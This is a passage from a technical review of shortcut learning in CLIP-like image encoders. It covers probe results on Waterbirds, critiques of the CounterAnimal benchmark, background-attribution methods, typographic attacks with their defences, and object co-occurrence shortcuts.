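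SigLIP 2, a more recent model from Google, behaves much like CLIP in this respect. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* compares it with a CLIP model of the same size that learned from LAION data. These are the worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| Encoder and task | Zero-shot | Ordinary probe | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 51.3 | 61.6 | 91.3 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 50.9 | 67.4 | 92.2 |
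| CLIP ViT-B/16, gender | 48.3 | 23.4 | 66.8 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, gender | 64.2 | 32.3 | 71.4 |

On Waterbirds, DFR scores about one point higher with SigLIP 2 than with CLIP, and zero-shot accuracy does not improve. The gender task uses cut-out photographs of people, with most women placed in kitchens and most men on construction sites. On this task, the ordinary probe again does worse than zero-shot classification, by 25 points for CLIP and 32 for SigLIP 2.

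Many of the cut-outs in the gender task are probably just hard to classify. Even when the same researchers retrained the encoders themselves to ignore backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose only to about 76%. DFR's low results on this task therefore may not mean that the embeddings lack information about the person.

*SpurLens* (2025) tested the image encoder inside Qwen2-VL, a chat model that accepts pictures. The study fitted a separate linear classifier for each of 15 object classes, then compared accuracy on two held-out sets of training-set photographs, the 100 with the strongest spurious cues and the 100 with the weakest. The classifiers were more accurate when the cues were present, though the difference varied widely between classes. Fitting them on more data raised accuracy on both sets and narrowed the difference. Since the encoder stayed the same, at least some of the original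 difference came from the small amount of data used to fit the classifiers.

### Subtle attributes

Birds and blond hair are fairly easy to see, so Dai and Joshi tested linear probes on a wider range of features. They applied DFR to ViT-L/14 embeddings for 29 CelebA attributes that are unevenly distributed between men and women. More than 25 of the probes exceeded 75% accuracy on their worst group, and the best five exceeded 95%. The attributes ranged from obvious ones, such as eyeglasses and hats, to subtle ones, such as narrow eyes and straight hair.

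Dai and Joshi treat DFR as roughly the best that a linear layer can do, but in the ResNet-50 results above it falls more than ten points short of the best linear probe. So a linear layer could probably read the few attributes that score below 75% more accurately than those scores suggest. A low score could also mean that the embedding holds the attribute in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can read, or that the annotators disagreed about whose hair is straight.

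They also measured how much the background lowers a probe's accuracy, by erasing it from the Waterbirds images with the outlines that come with the dataset. Without the backgrounds, an ordinary probe reached 91.1% on its worst group with a CLIP ViT and 87.2% with the ResNet. With the backgrounds in place, DFR reached only 85.7% and 80.4%. Either the background makes the encoder represent the bird less well, or DFR missed some of the information in the embedding. The second explanation looks plausible for the ResNet, because *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reached 86.8% on ResNet-50 embeddings with the backgrounds still there.

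### From a good probe to good features

The probe that reached a worst-group accuracy of 93% was trained on data that included waterbirds on land, labelled as such, so its accuracy does not prove that CLIP has learned clean features of birds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* also tested training data in which bird and background always match. The ordinary probe's worst-group accuracy fell from 61.6% to 24.5% for CLIP and from 67.4% to 21.9% for SigLIP 2, far below zero-shot accuracy in both cases. The embeddings contained as much information about birds as before, but nothing in the training data indicated which information the probe should use. DFR cannot be used with this training data because two of the four groups are empty.

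#### Cancelling the background

A probe can also succeed on embeddings in which bird and background are thoroughly mixed. In the theoretical model of Setlur and colleagues, the trained image encoder outputs two numbers:

$$\phi_1=\cos\theta\;\tilde{x}_r-\sin\theta\;x_c,\qquad \phi_2=\sin\theta\;\tilde{x}_r+\cos\theta\;x_c$$

Here $\tilde{x}_r$ is the core feature after rescaling and $x_c$ is the background. The class prompts respond only to $\phi_2$, which consists mostly of background when θ is small. But a probe may combine the two numbers:

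$$\cos\theta\;\phi_1+\sin\theta\;\phi_2=\tilde{x}_r$$

The background terms cancel, leaving only the core feature. A linear probe can therefore recover the bird perfectly, even though neither number in the embedding depends on the bird alone. This model predicts that zero-shot classification can still fail badly on the same embeddings.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* describes a test on 300,000 composite images, each made from an object and a background scene. The researchers embedded the object, the scene and the composite separately, then compared the composite's embedding with the sum of the other two. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2. These figures overstate how closely the sum matches the composite, because the embeddings of all natural images point in broadly similar directions. Still, if an embedding is even roughly the sum of an object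 part and a background part, a probe can remove much of the background's influence by using a direction along which backgrounds don't differ.

Dai and Joshi did the subtraction explicitly. They embedded a photograph of a background, removed the component along that vector from the embedding of each bird image, and gave the remainder to an ordinary probe. The result for the CLIP ViT depended on which photograph they used:

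| Background removed from the embedding | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3 |
| One random scene of any kind | 70.1 |
| One random natural scene | 77.7 |
| The image's own background | 88.2 |

Subtraction helps only to the extent that it matches the background in the image. A probe fitted to Waterbirds has learned to subtract forests and lakes, so a high score on that benchmark gives little assurance that the probe will correctly classify a gull in a car park.

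#### Decodable and used

A feature is decodable if some probe can recover it from the embedding. Probes don't measure whether a classifier uses the feature, meaning that its output changes when we change only that feature in the image.

Octadion and colleagues trained probes on frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings and found that they could decode both the class and the spurious feature. Their best class probes reached worst-group accuracies of 83.8% on Waterbirds and 90.5% on CelebA. Given one random image with a water background and one with a land background, a background probe ranked them correctly 97.6% of the time. A gender probe ranked pairs of images correctly 99.9% of the time. After the researchers removed 20 directions from the embeddings, one after another, probes for background and gender were close to guessing. The original results show that the same encoder can support both a good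 bird classifier and a good background classifier, and which one a user gets depends on the weights or prompts applied to it.

Finding out which features a classifier uses requires changing the image. Dai and Joshi did this for zero-shot CLIP by erasing the backgrounds of bird photos. In all three models they tested, accuracy rose for both groups of birds whose background had conflicted with their type, and fell for waterbirds that had been on water, so the models had been using the background. Accuracy changed relatively little for landbirds that had been on land. Dai and Joshi infer that CLIP relies more on water to recognise waterbirds than on land to recognise landbirds. However, a general preference for the answer "landbird" would produce the same asymmetry, because it would help keep landbirds, but not waterbirds, correctly classified when a helpful background is removed.

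## Testing on photographs of animals in unusual places

Waterbirds images are collages, so a model's errors on them may come from cut-out edges or odd scenes as well as from reliance on the background. Wang and colleagues therefore built a dataset of real photographs, CounterAnimal. It shows 45 kinds of animal, each on one background where CLIP usually recognises it and on another where CLIP does worse. Every CLIP model they tested was less accurate on the second background, most by 10 to 25 points. They also concluded that ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet are more robust to this change than CLIP, the reverse of what earlier tests had suggested. Both that conclusion and the background's role in the lost accuracy are open to dispute.

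### Why earlier tests may flatter CLIP

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from tests on variants of ImageNet, where it loses much less accuracy than ImageNet-trained classifiers do. These test sets keep the ImageNet categories but use sketches, odd viewpoints or unusually difficult photographs. Wang and colleagues object that the designers of these sets had the weaknesses of ImageNet models in mind. CLIP's training data may also include images very similar to the test images.

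Testing on images that one classifier gets wrong can make an equally good classifier look much better. Suppose classifiers A and B each misclassify 20% of all photographs, and their errors are unrelated. On the photographs that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. ImageNet-A, a popular variant of ImageNet, consists of photographs that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 misclassified. CLIP learned from different data and so makes partly different errors, which gives it an advantage on such a set whether or not it relies less on shortcuts.

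### Building CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues built a set around CLIP's failures instead, in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife photographs, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed poor photographs by hand, such as mislabelled or damaged ones, and ones in which something hid most of the animal or the animal filled too little of the frame.
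3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph, choosing from 14 options such as water, snow, grass, sky, road and "human" (a beetle on someone's hand, for example).
4. They classified the photographs with one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, using the prompt "A photo of {label}." and all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept an animal if accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became its easy group and the one with the lowest its hard group.

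This left 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model used to select them recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

Later papers often call the two groups "common" and "rare", but the fourth step sorted backgrounds by the model's accuracy, not by how common they were. An animal's background could be hard for reasons unrelated to how often that background appears in CLIP's training data.

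### What the models scored

The figures below are averages over the 45 animals, so each animal counts equally however many photographs it has. The rows run from lowest to highest easy-group accuracy.

| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (the selecting model) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
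| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x64 | OpenAI | 80.3 | 66.8 | 13.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |
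| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, 384-pixel input | DFN-5B | 90.2 | 83.7 | 6.6 |

Wang and colleagues draw three conclusions about CLIP models from results like these:

- Larger models drop less. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrinks from 20.0 points for a ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest, a ViT-bigG/14.
- More data alone hardly helps. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, about five times as many image-caption pairs, reduces the drop by about one point for a ViT-B/16 and by less than two for a ViT-L/14.
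- Better data helps. DataComp and DFN are web datasets that their makers filtered strictly. A ViT-L/14 drops 9.4 points after training on DataComp-1B and 10.2 after DFN-2B, compared with 16.0 after LAION-2B.

The comparison of 194 models by Sarridis and colleagues tests such patterns on a much wider range of checkpoints.

### Comparing models of equal accuracy

The size of the drop is a poor measure of robustness. One CLIP model, trained on only 1.4 million image-caption pairs, had by far the smallest drop, from 0.02% on the easy photographs to 0.01% on the hard ones, because it recognises almost nothing. The chat models LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 also had fairly small drops, of 10.0 and 8.3 points, but they correctly named fewer than half of the animals in the easy photographs, even with only 20 names to choose from.

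It is fairer to compare models with the same accuracy on the easy photographs. At about 73% easy accuracy, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and VGG-11, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, score within half a point of each other on the hard photographs. The same CLIP architecture trained on LAION-400M scores about four points lower. At about 80%, OpenAI's largest ResNet beats an ImageNet ViT-B/32 by more than two points. At 85%, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 beats a CLIP model of the same size by more than four points. Near 89%, ConvNeXt-L beats the DataComp ViT-L/14 by 1.6 points, but the DFN-5B model, which has slightly higher easy accuracy, beats both. These comparisons do not support the claim that ImageNet training generally makes models more robust than CLIP training.

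#### Effective robustness

Effective robustness extends this comparison to models without an exact match. It is a model's accuracy on the hard photographs minus the accuracy that a baseline would predict from its easy accuracy:

$$\rho(h)=a_{\text{hard}}(h)-\beta\big(a_{\text{easy}}(h)\big)$$

The baseline β is a line fitted to the results of reference models, here the 15 ImageNet models that Wang and colleagues tested. A least-squares fit gives approximately

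$$\beta(a)=1.485\,a-52.7$$

with accuracies in per cent. A model on this line gains about one and a half points on the hard photographs for every point on the easy ones, so any improvement in general accuracy shrinks the drop. The straight line is crude, and the ImageNet models themselves lie up to 3.5 points from it.

The prompt turns out to matter as much as the model. Wang and colleagues also tested CLIP with the average of OpenAI's 80 prompt templates. The table shows effective robustness, in points, for both choices:

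| CLIP model | One prompt | 80 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (the selecting model) | −10.0 | −3.1 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | −3.7 | −2.3 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | −3.1 | −1.8 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | −3.8 | −1.4 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| ViT-H/14, 384-pixel input, DFN-5B | +2.4 | +3.8 |

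Most CLIP models fall below the ImageNet line with one prompt, but with 80 prompts nearly all of them are as close to it as the ImageNet models are. This leaves the ImageNet models with little advantage after accounting for easy accuracy. Many of them still have smaller drops, however, and Wang and colleagues write that the longer list of prompts does not change their main conclusion.

Wang and colleagues report that model size and data quality still help when they measure effective robustness, but the benefit of size is small when measured against the ImageNet line. With one prompt, the LAION-2B models go from −2.8 for the ViT-B/16 to −0.4 for the ViT-bigG/14, a gain of 2.4 points, while the drop shrinks by more than nine points. Filtered data clearly improves the ViT-L/14 but hardly changes the ViT-B/16. The larger model is still the better choice for a user who wants more hard photographs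 classified correctly, although its advantage comes mostly from recognising animals better everywhere.

### Selection by CLIP's own errors

The objection to ImageNet-A also applies to CounterAnimal, because a set built from one CLIP model's failures puts that model, and probably its close relatives, at a disadvantage. The results show this. With one prompt, the model used to select the photographs is 10 points below the ImageNet line, and the ViT-B/32 models trained on other datasets are four to seven points below it. No CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 or larger encoder is more than about four points below it.

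Chance may also have contributed. An average class has about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs, so the difference between its two accuracies has a standard error of about five or six points, and the threshold for keeping a class was five points. Picking the best and worst of several backgrounds makes a large difference due to chance even more likely. But chance can't explain most of the effect, because the accuracy of the model used for the selection fell by at least 10 points on every class and by 30 on average.

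For a few classes, other models did better on the hard background. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 recognised hyenas slightly more often on roads (hard) than on grass, and the LAION-400M ViT-B/16 recognised 85.0% of beavers on grass (hard) and 75.7% in water. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their selection may have overfitted the model used to make it. They suspect it overfitted the prompt even more, since switching to 80 prompts reduced that model's drop from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

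#### A second set, selected by an ImageNet model

In their appendices, Wang and colleagues defend the procedure mainly by repeating it with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the selecting model. On the resulting set, CounterAnimal-I, the ranking reverses. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scores 73.5% on the easy photographs and 56.6% on the hard ones, while VGG-11 scores 73.8% and 46.7%. They infer that CLIP and ImageNet models have learned different spurious features from their different training data, and that each kind of model needs its own test.

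The two sets together suggest something else as well. If CounterAnimal captured shortcuts peculiar to CLIP, then CLIP models should drop less on CounterAnimal-I. Many do not:

| Model | Drop on CounterAnimal | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 9.4 | 11.8 |
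| VGG-11, ImageNet | 17.3 | 27.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |

For CLIP models with a ViT-B/16 or larger encoder, the two drops are usually within two points of each other, whereas ImageNet models do much worse on the set selected against them. This is evidence against the claim that CounterAnimal isolates weaknesses specific to CLIP, and if anything it favours CLIP. But the evidence is limited because the two sets overlap. For example, vultures have sky as the easy background and trees as the hard one in both sets.

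#### How common the backgrounds are

Their other defence is a count of backgrounds in web data. They searched LAION-5B, a dataset of the same kind as CLIP's training data, for each animal's name and classified the backgrounds of the 100 closest matches. For polar bears, they found 17 images with snow and one with grass. They list counts for 44 animals, 42 of which have counts for the same two backgrounds as the test photographs. The easy background was more common for 34 of those 42. This supports the idea that CLIP does worse on backgrounds it has rarely seen with the animal, although many of the counts are very small.

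Arctic foxes are one of the exceptions. Grass was slightly more common than snow in their photographs (26 images against 23), yet the selecting model recognised 67.5% of the foxes on snow and only 26.1% on grass. A likely reason is the fox's coat, which is white in winter and brown or grey in summer. The foxes themselves would then look different in the two settings, and a model that ignored backgrounds could still recognise fewer of the foxes on grass. The same applies to ptarmigans, grouse that also turn white in winter.

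Wang and colleagues also tested their theorem in an experiment with artificially coloured backgrounds, which concerns the effect of captions more than these photographs.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

Many things can change along with the background, as the Arctic fox's coat does. A flamingo in the sky has its wings spread, while one in water is usually standing. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure how much of the drop in accuracy the background alone causes.

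#### Removing the background

The direct test is to erase the background and see whether the drop disappears. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to divide each photograph into objects. They placed each object on plain grey, cropped the picture around it and classified the result. They took the animal to be the object that CLIP gave the highest probability of having the correct label. They acknowledge that using the correct label this way is cheating, but it shows what a good choice of object could achieve.

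Removing the background reduced the gap between easy and hard photographs from 15.0 to 8.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a drop of a little under half. A version that didn't use the correct label reduced it to 8.8. For a few models the gap barely changed, staying at around 10 points for the DataComp ViT-L/14 and around 6 for a DFN-5B ViT-H/14. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the background matters but that the hard photographs may simply be harder by about 8 to 10 points.

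The same procedure worked much better on Waterbirds, where it raised the worst-group accuracy of the same ViT-L/14 from 83.6% to 96.0%. The same kinds of birds appear on both backgrounds in Waterbirds, so little besides the background can differ between the groups. The contrast suggests that the remaining gap on CounterAnimal isn't just a failure of the method. But the estimate could be too high or too low. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which may have helped on the hard photographs for reasons unrelated to the background. On the other hand, camouflaged animals are hard to cut out, so the segmentation may have worked less well on the photographs where the background does the most harm.

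In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) used a gentler version of the test. They found each animal with an object detector and cropped the photograph to a box around it, which leaves some background in the corners. The difference between the groups fell from 15.5 to 13.2 points for a CLIP ViT-B/32, from 8.7 to 7.4 for a ViT-L/14 and from 6.1 to 5.8 for SigLIP 2. Their accuracies are higher than those of Wang and colleagues, probably because their models had fewer class names to choose from.

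They also ran the opposite test, covering the animal and leaving only its silhouette and surroundings. SigLIP 2 still named 84.0% of the animals correctly in the easy group and 75.9% in the hard group. The silhouette of a flamingo or a turtle is enough to identify the animal, and the detector missed parts of some animals, such as thin spiders, so the background does not account for all of this accuracy.

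#### Faults in the photographs

Janouskova and colleagues looked through the dataset to find out why removing backgrounds helped so little. They found many duplicate photographs and some with no visible animal, despite the manual cleaning. They also point to the green iguanas, whose easy background is earth and whose hard background is shrubs. Even a person has difficulty seeing a green iguana among green leaves. The background contributes to such errors by hiding the animal rather than by suggesting a different one, so a model that didn't rely on shortcuts would have the same trouble.

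Duplicates have a different effect. They make the groups smaller than they appear and the accuracies less certain, without necessarily favouring either group.

#### Finding the regions behind each error

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to assign a cause to every error separately. They studied a CLIP ViT-B/16, which divides a 224-pixel image into 196 square patches and computes a vector for each. Their method works as follows:

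1. Group the patches by the similarity of their vectors, so that fur, grass and sky tend to form separate clusters.
2. Run the encoder again for each cluster $k$, preventing every layer from using the patches in that cluster.
3. Measure how far the similarity between the image and the predicted class name falls, from $s$ to $s_k$. The importance of the cluster is its share of all such falls:

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

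4. Compare the resulting map with an outline of the foreground from a segmentation model, GroundedSAM. If the map overlaps mainly with the background, count the error as a background error.

For the other errors, the chat model GPT-4o was given the true and predicted class names and asked whether the two classes look alike. For example, mistaking a siamang for a chimpanzee confuses similar species, while mistaking a cat for an aeroplane does not.

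The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group to the background. Confusion between similar species accounts for 60.4% of the errors across the whole dataset. The researchers conclude that accuracy on CounterAnimal does not reliably measure how much a model depends on the background.

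Background errors make up nearly the same percentage of errors in both groups, but the hard group has more errors overall. They therefore affect about 2.0 of every 100 easy photographs and 3.4 of every 100 hard ones. That accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference between the groups, or about a tenth. Rubinstein and colleagues found a share of nearly half by removing backgrounds, though they used a larger model.

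#### Weaknesses of the method

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the importance map measures. It shows which regions make the image similar to the predicted name, but an error depends on how much more similar the image is to that name than to the correct one. Suppose CLIP labels a polar bear on grass "brown bear". Hiding the bear might lower the similarity to both names by 0.10, while hiding the grass might lower the similarity to "brown bear" by 0.02 and leave "polar bear" unchanged. The map would then give the bear 83% of the importance, and GPT-4o would rate the two species as similar. But if "brown bear" led by only 0.01, hiding the grass would change the label to "polar bear". A better test would measure how hiding each region changes that lead.

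Many errors on CounterAnimal are probably narrow ones of this kind. When Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's top five, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 94.7% on the easy photographs and 88.2% on the hard ones, a drop of 6.5 points, compared with 16.5 when only the first answer counted. The model usually ranks the right animal near the top. When two candidates score closely, a small effect from the background can change which one comes first, and the attribution method would record the error as a confusion of similar species.

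The definition of the foreground also makes errors less likely to be attributed to the background. Agarwal and colleagues asked GroundedSAM for both the named class and "foreground objects", so that distracting objects such as a bucket would count as foreground. But a spurious feature can be an object. In CounterAnimal, the hard background for dung beetles and cicadas is people, and if the segmentation model counts a hand as a foreground object, an error caused by the hand isn't counted as a background error.

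The method identifies regions that matter to CLIP. When Agarwal and colleagues progressively replaced the pixels the method ranked highest with noise, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell faster than with any other method they compared. The GroundedSAM outlines also agreed closely with human-made ones on ImageNet photographs. Neither check tests whether the method finds the region that determined the outcome of a close decision.

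### COVAR, a set with controlled changes

Agarwal and colleagues propose a replacement, COVAR, that changes the background while keeping the object the same. They start with 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, which include vehicles and furniture as well as animals. They instruct an image-editing model, Emu2, to put each object in front of 20 new backgrounds, such as a snowy landscape or a cosy living room, without changing the object. This produces 33,000 images. They then make 11 more versions of each image: four at smaller scales, two from new viewpoints, two flips, a shift, a crop and a rotation. The full set has 396,000 images.

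Changing only the background of the photographs lowered the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points. Accuracy barely fell for chimpanzees and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for slugs, alligator lizards and water ouzels (small birds that live along streams). By the same attribution method as before, background errors made up 15.6% of all errors, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. The model often labeled images with railway tracks in the background as "locomotive" or "bullet train", whatever object was in front of the tracks.

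The average drop may overstate the effect of the background. Emu2 can damage the object while replacing its surroundings, and no control condition measures how much of the drop comes from that damage. Such a control would have the editing model redraw each object's original background and measure the resulting loss of accuracy. Some of the combinations are also far stranger than a polar bear on grass. A warplane in a living room tests whether CLIP can recognise an object without any help from context, which is harder than recognising one in an uncommon but plausible habitat.

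#### Small objects

Shrinking the object had the largest effect. To do this, Agarwal and colleagues placed each image on a canvas up to eight times as large and had a generative model fill in the surroundings. Background errors became a larger share of all errors in each of the 18 models they tested. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the share rose from 15.6% to 33.9% while accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, so background errors rose from about 7 to about 25 in every 100 images. CLIP recognised one African elephant at full size but labelled it a "freight car" when it was small and stood near railway tracks.

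Some of the increase in the share of background errors is unavoidable. At an eighth of its original size, an object that filled a 224-pixel image is 28 pixels wide and covers less than two of the model's patches in each direction. This leaves little evidence about the object, so any classifier that has to answer will depend on the rest of the picture. The importance map is also less exact for objects smaller than a few patches. But changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much as shrinking did and hardly changed the share of background errors, which suggests that low accuracy alone does not explain the increase.

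The result also reveals a bias in CounterAnimal. In the second step of building it, Wang and colleagues discarded photographs in which the animal does not fill most of the frame. CLIP probably depends on the background most in those photographs, so the set may understate how often the background misleads CLIP in ordinary wildlife pictures, where the animal is often far away. The set may also exaggerate the background's role by including photographs that are hard for other reasons. Anyone using CLIP on images from a fixed wildlife camera should test it separately on small and distant animals.

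### Newer uses of the photographs

In 2026, researchers began to use CounterAnimal for training as well as testing. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's image representations, uses the easy photographs for training and validation and all the hard ones for testing. A classifier therefore learns from animals in places where CLIP recognises them easily and is tested on animals in other places. A drop in its accuracy can still have any of the causes described above, because the two groups of photographs are unchanged.

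*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* deals with part of that problem by pairing animals that look alike, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, two kinds of grouse. In training, each bird appears on only one background, for example ptarmigans on snow and prairie chickens on grass. CounterAnimal has photographs of both birds on both backgrounds, so the test set can contain the swapped combinations, along with some held-out photographs of the original ones. A classifier that has learned only to associate snow with ptarmigans will mistake prairie chickens on snow for ptarmigans and ptarmigans on grass for prairie chickens, a pattern that general difficulty alone would not produce. The ptarmigan is an awkward choice, though, because it loses its white winter plumage when the snow goes. A classifier that had learned to recognise the white bird and ignore the snow would therefore fail on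 the same photographs.

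## Looking for shortcuts other than the background

The tests described so far all start from a feature someone already suspected, usually the background. Finding an unsuspected shortcut takes two steps. The first is to identify candidates, such as objects missing from misclassified photographs, or parts of the embedding that contribute unusually strongly to a prediction. The second is to change only the candidate feature, in images not used in the search, and see whether the predictions change. Many published searches stop after the first step.

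Researchers have found four other kinds of shortcut in language-supervised models: written words, accompanying objects, watermarks and traces left by the camera. Classifiers trained without captions also use the last three. Only the tendency to classify an object by the meaning of a word written on it appears to come from captions.

### Written words

In 2021 Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on objects and found that CLIP named the word on the label instead of the object. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes this as the first account of what researchers now call a typographic attack. The error is understandable because reading words in pictures helps CLIP match them with captions during training. A picture that contains the word "taxi" often has a caption that contains it too.

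In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes of an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. They made a control version of each photograph by painting over the word in the colour of the note. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

| Model | Training data | Word painted over (%) | Word visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
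| CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1 | 40.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5 | 74.7 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2 | 81.4 |

Guessing would score 50%, so OpenAI's models chose the written word more often than the object. The average drop over 99 models was 26 points. This is a harsh test, because the written word is always one of the two possible answers. A user whose list of classes doesn't include the word should see fewer such errors.

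Training data made a clear difference to the scores, but model size did not. A ViT-B/16 trained on CommonPool, a large collection of web images, scored 88.7%. The same architecture scored 71.2% when trained only on the CommonPool images that an OpenAI CLIP model rated as similar to their captions. Such a filter probably favours pictures with the caption's words printed in them. Some of the robust models may just be worse at reading, though. A ViT-B/16 trained on the smaller of two DataComp datasets scored 80.1%, compared with 68.4% for one trained on the larger.

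The standard form of this test requires a text encoder, so there is no direct comparison with models that lack one. But an encoder trained only with category labels has had little opportunity to learn that the letters t-a-x-i stand for a car.

#### Remedies

The main remedies in 2025 and 2026 don't change CLIP's weights. Defense-Prefix, an older method, adds a learned token to the class prompts, while *Dyslexify* (2025) works on the image encoder. A vision transformer collects information from the image patches into an extra vector, the class token, which becomes the embedding. Attention heads control how much each patch contributes, and some heads in the late layers mainly pass on information about written text. Dyslexify finds those heads and stops them from passing patch information to the class token.

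Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find the heads without class labels. They split each head's output into many small components and collect the images that activate each component most. If those images show similar things, such as mallards, the component probably represents an object. If the images have little in common except that they contain writing, it probably represents text. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B. The first column covers ordinary photographs, and the others cover three sets of typographic attacks.

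| Method | No attack | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, by image similarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, by response to added text | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

With more data for finding the heads, Dyslexify reached 72.2% on PAINT, slightly ahead of both newer versions. Accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by at most one point on average, but one ViT-bigG/14 model lost 2.9 points. Suppressing a head only when its output is unusually strong cut that loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the benefit.

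All these methods make typographic attacks less effective without stopping them. They also remove the model's ability to read text, which some users need, for example to sort medicine boxes by their labels. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is a poor measure of this loss.

### Objects that accompany the class

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, searched ImageNet for objects whose absence makes CLIP fail. A detector that finds objects by name first recorded which items from a long list appeared in each photograph. For each class and each object $s$, they then compared CLIP's accuracy with and without the object:

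$$\delta(s)=\text{acc}(s\text{ present})-\text{acc}(s\text{ absent})$$

They ranked the differences and inspected the largest ones, because an object can also be a legitimate part of the class. For OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 they list five spurious ones:

| Class | Difference (points) | Accompanying object | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | 62.1 | Baby | Water bottle |
| Can opener | 45.2 | Can | Letter opener |
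| Eraser | 18.5 | Hand | Pencil case |
| Whistle | 15.2 | Ring | Padlock |
| Pencil sharpener | 8.4 | Pencil | Pencil case |

The pacifier result looks reliable. It was measured on training photographs, and the difference on validation photographs was 69.2 points, although ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class. The can opener result is less certain. In a validation test with only can openers and letter openers, CLIP's accuracy on its worst group was 75.0%, so the difference there was at most 25 points. Having fewer possible answers may explain some of the change, and so may chance, since the largest of many thousands of measured differences is usually an overestimate.

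A search by named attributes has other weaknesses. Photographs of can openers without cans may show more unusual designs, and the errors could come from those designs instead of the missing can. Erasing the can from the other photographs would show whether its absence causes the errors. The detector also finds only objects on its list, so the search misses anything that isn't an object, such as lighting or contrast, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

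#### What heatmaps add

To check that CLIP relied on the baby, Yang and colleagues used GradCAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that most support a class. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how well the heatmap for the correct class covers the object compared with the heatmaps for other classes.

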